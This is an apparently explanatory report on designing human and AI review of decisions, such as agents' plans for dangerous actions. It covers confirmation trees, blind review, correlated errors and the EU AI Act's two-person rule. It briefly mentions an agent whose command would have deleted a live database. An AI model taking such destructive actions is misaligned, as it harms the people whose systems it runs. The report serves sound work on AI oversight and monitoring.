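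The organisers can get 200 more expert reviews. A fourth AI of the same kind would find at most 30 more acceptable papers. If experts instead read a random 192 of the 800 papers that nobody nominated, they would find at least 36 acceptable papers on average and could estimate the total number missed to within 50. This audit would use nearly all 200 reviews, while the fourth AI might need far fewer. But only the audit would show, without assumptions about the AIs, how many acceptable papers the system misses, and the sample it needs does not grow with the number of AI reviewers.

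In plan review, a company could check every jointly approved plan that might cause serious damage, along with a few hundred chosen at random from the rest. Keeping the two sets of results separate would prevent the risky plans from distorting the estimate for ordinary ones.

### Accepting agreement and settling disputes

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analyses a procedure in which a human and an AI judge each item separately. If they agree, their verdict stands. If they disagree, a second human decides. All extra reviews therefore go to disputes, and at least one person approves every final verdict.

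If each person is right with probability h and the machine with probability m, and all errors are independent, the tree is right with probability

hm + h²(1 − m) + (1 − h)mh

The tree accepts the verdict when the first human and the machine agree, and calls a second human to decide when they disagree. It is right when the first human and the machine are both right, or when only one of them is right and the second human is also right. If the humans and the machine are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the tree is right 89.6% of the time. A majority vote of three people is equally accurate, but it needs an average of 2.32 human reviews per item if the third person is called only when the first two disagree, compared with 1.32 for the tree.

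Berger and colleagues model correlated errors by letting the machine and the second human each copy the first human some of the time. When both correlations are 0.4, the tree's accuracy drops to 83.5%, leaving 16.5% of items wrong. On 10.4% of items, the first human and the machine agree on the wrong answer, so the second human never sees the item. Even a perfect tiebreaker could correct only the other 6.1%.

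When the researchers varied the accuracies and correlations, the tree beat both the machine alone and the human majority only if people and the machine were about equally accurate and their errors were not strongly correlated. It never did so when both correlations were high.

They then tested the tree on six existing datasets: two on skin cancer, two on geopolitical forecasts, one on deepfake videos and one on whether defendants would be rearrested. The tree was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human reviews. It also beat majority votes of 15 people.

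But the machine alone was more accurate than the tree on all six datasets, so much of the tree's advantage over the human majority probably came from replacing a person with a more accurate machine. The tree makes most sense for an organisation that needs a person to approve every decision, whether for legal reasons or because it doesn't trust the machine to be as accurate in live work as it was in tests.

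An organisation can also use the tree to choose which errors to avoid, by changing how readily the AI rejects items. In the plan example, suppose a stricter setting halves the AI's false approval rate to 10% and lowers its approval rate for good plans from 95% to 85%. With the correlation still at 0.4, the human and the AI would jointly approve 68 bad plans out of 10,000 instead of 104. But the number of good plans in dispute would rise from 513 to about 1,105.

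### Separate verdicts or advice

Most organisations show the AI's verdict to a person who then decides. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this arrangement with the tree on ten datasets, containing over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions in colonoscopies and spotting false headlines. The tree was more accurate on all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points overall. When the AI also explained its advice, the tree did better in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equally well in two and worse in three. All three worse results involved fake hotel reviews, which people could barely tell from real ones, so the tiebreakers did little better than chance.

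The tree's advantage came from items the AI got right.

| When the first human and the AI disagreed | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A person who saw the AI's advice ended up right | 34% | 80% |
| A separate tiebreaker was right | 71% | 47% |

People who saw the advice mostly kept their own answer, so they missed many corrections but were protected from the AI's mistakes. The AI was right 77% of the time, so the tree gained more than it lost. But on the items the AI got wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than people who saw the advice.

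When the first human was right and the AI was wrong, the second human, acting as tiebreaker, sided with the first only 47% of the time. Items that mislead an AI often mislead people too. If tiebreakers did as badly when reviewing plans for dangerous actions, the tree would approve many bad plans that the first human had correctly rejected. A company that fears false approvals more than delays should let one rejection block a plan, or give the tiebreaker evidence that the first two reviewers lacked.

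The comparison also favours the tree because it uses more human work. Advice needs one person per item, while the tree needed a second person for 22% to 49% of items, depending on the dataset. Because tiebreakers see only a minority of items, Berger and colleagues suggest using scarce experts for this role. On the five datasets where they could compare individuals, the least accurate third of people gained 17 points over AI advice when someone from the most accurate third broke their ties. But an expert who only settles disputes never sees the items on which a less experienced colleague and the AI made the same mistake.

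### When one reviewer is enough

Some items may not need two reviewers. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with online participants who judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web and saw a calibrated probability, from OpenAI's GPT-4o, that the statement was true. When that probability was below 33% or above 69%, participants who saw it did worse than if they had followed it. When it was 50%, participants were right 62% of the time. The researchers concluded that the AI should decide the cases where it was confident and people should decide the rest.

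A second experiment tested several policies.

| Policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without seeing its probability | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |

The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time, and even a statistical rule that combined people's answers with the AI's probabilities in the best possible way reached only 75.3%. Dividing the statements between people and the AI captured nearly all the available benefit, and showing people the AI's probability on their share made no significant difference. The last policy in the table cut human time per statement by 55% compared with showing people the AI's probability on everything.

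This result counts against pairing reviewers by default, but it assumes that running a bad plan does as much harm as blocking a good one. If running a bad plan does 100 times as much harm, the AI should approve a plan alone only when it is more than 99% sure the plan is good. The AI's probabilities also have to be reliable at that level, and some models are consistently wrong on the items that matter, as Claude Sonnet was on some of Shi and colleagues' unsafe robot tasks. A company that lets an AI decide alone therefore also needs to check a random sample of those decisions.

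### Making the reviewers' errors less alike

Blind review has to work in both directions to prevent copying. The human records a verdict before seeing the AI's, and the AI's instructions do not mention that anyone has approved the plan, or how senior that person is. Both can then read each other's reasons and revise their verdicts, provided the pipeline keeps the originals as a record of two separate judgements.

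Blind review makes disputes more common, and someone has to settle them. It also rules out some useful designs, such as the hospital AI described earlier, which moves suspicious scans to the top of the queue. A radiologist who opens the next scan may already know the AI's verdict, and hiding it would mean giving up the faster treatment the queue is meant to provide.

Another option is to give the reviewers different evidence. The AI might read an agent's full log while the human sees a list of everything the plan would change. Each reviewer may become less accurate, and both may miss a flaw that is visible only by comparing the log with the list. Some loss of accuracy is acceptable. If different evidence lowered the correlation from 0.4 to 0.1, the AI's false approval rate could rise from 20% to about 42% before the pair jointly approved more bad plans than they did with the same evidence.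 It is often simpler to give the human extra evidence without the AI's verdict, as Jain and colleagues did.

Tests that someone can run are better still, because their results don't depend on how convincing a plan looks. *DIANOIA* distinguishes tasks where a check can fully settle the answer, such as running code against a full set of tests, from tasks where a check gives only partial evidence and tasks with no outside check. In Grigorev's case, a dry run listing every resource the command would delete could have revealed that the live database was among them.

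Tests take time to write, and some need a safe copy of the system to run on. They also cover only the problems their author thought of, so if the AI that reviews a plan also writes the tests for it, the tests may miss the same danger that the review missed.

The last option is a reviewer with different training. A second AI from another company is the cheapest choice, but Kohli's and Gorbett's results suggest that it helps little. Byun and Wilder also mostly failed to change a model's errors by prompting, and they recommend training models specifically to supply what people miss. That requires records of people's mistakes, which most organisations don't have. A human specialist, such as a security engineer reviewing code that a general programmer and an AI have approved, may miss quite different mistakes but costs more and may be a worse judge of everything outside the specialism. Whichever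 reviewer a company chooses, it should measure how many of the first reviewer's false approvals the new one catches, because different training does not guarantee different mistakes.

### The European rule on two people

The European Union's AI Act requires two people to judge certain biometric matches separately. The rule has a broad exception: it does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

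The requirement is not yet in force. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, an amending regulation left the human oversight duties unchanged but postponed the main deadline by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the group of high-risk systems that includes biometric identification. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, says that the Act applies in part and will take full effect in 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendment for mainly buying time.

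Having two people verify a match separately prevents one from copying the other, but it doesn't make their errors independent. A false match from a face-recognition system is usually someone who looks a lot like the person being searched for, so both people compare the same two similar faces. Checking where the matched person was at the time would give one of them evidence that doesn't depend on the resemblance.
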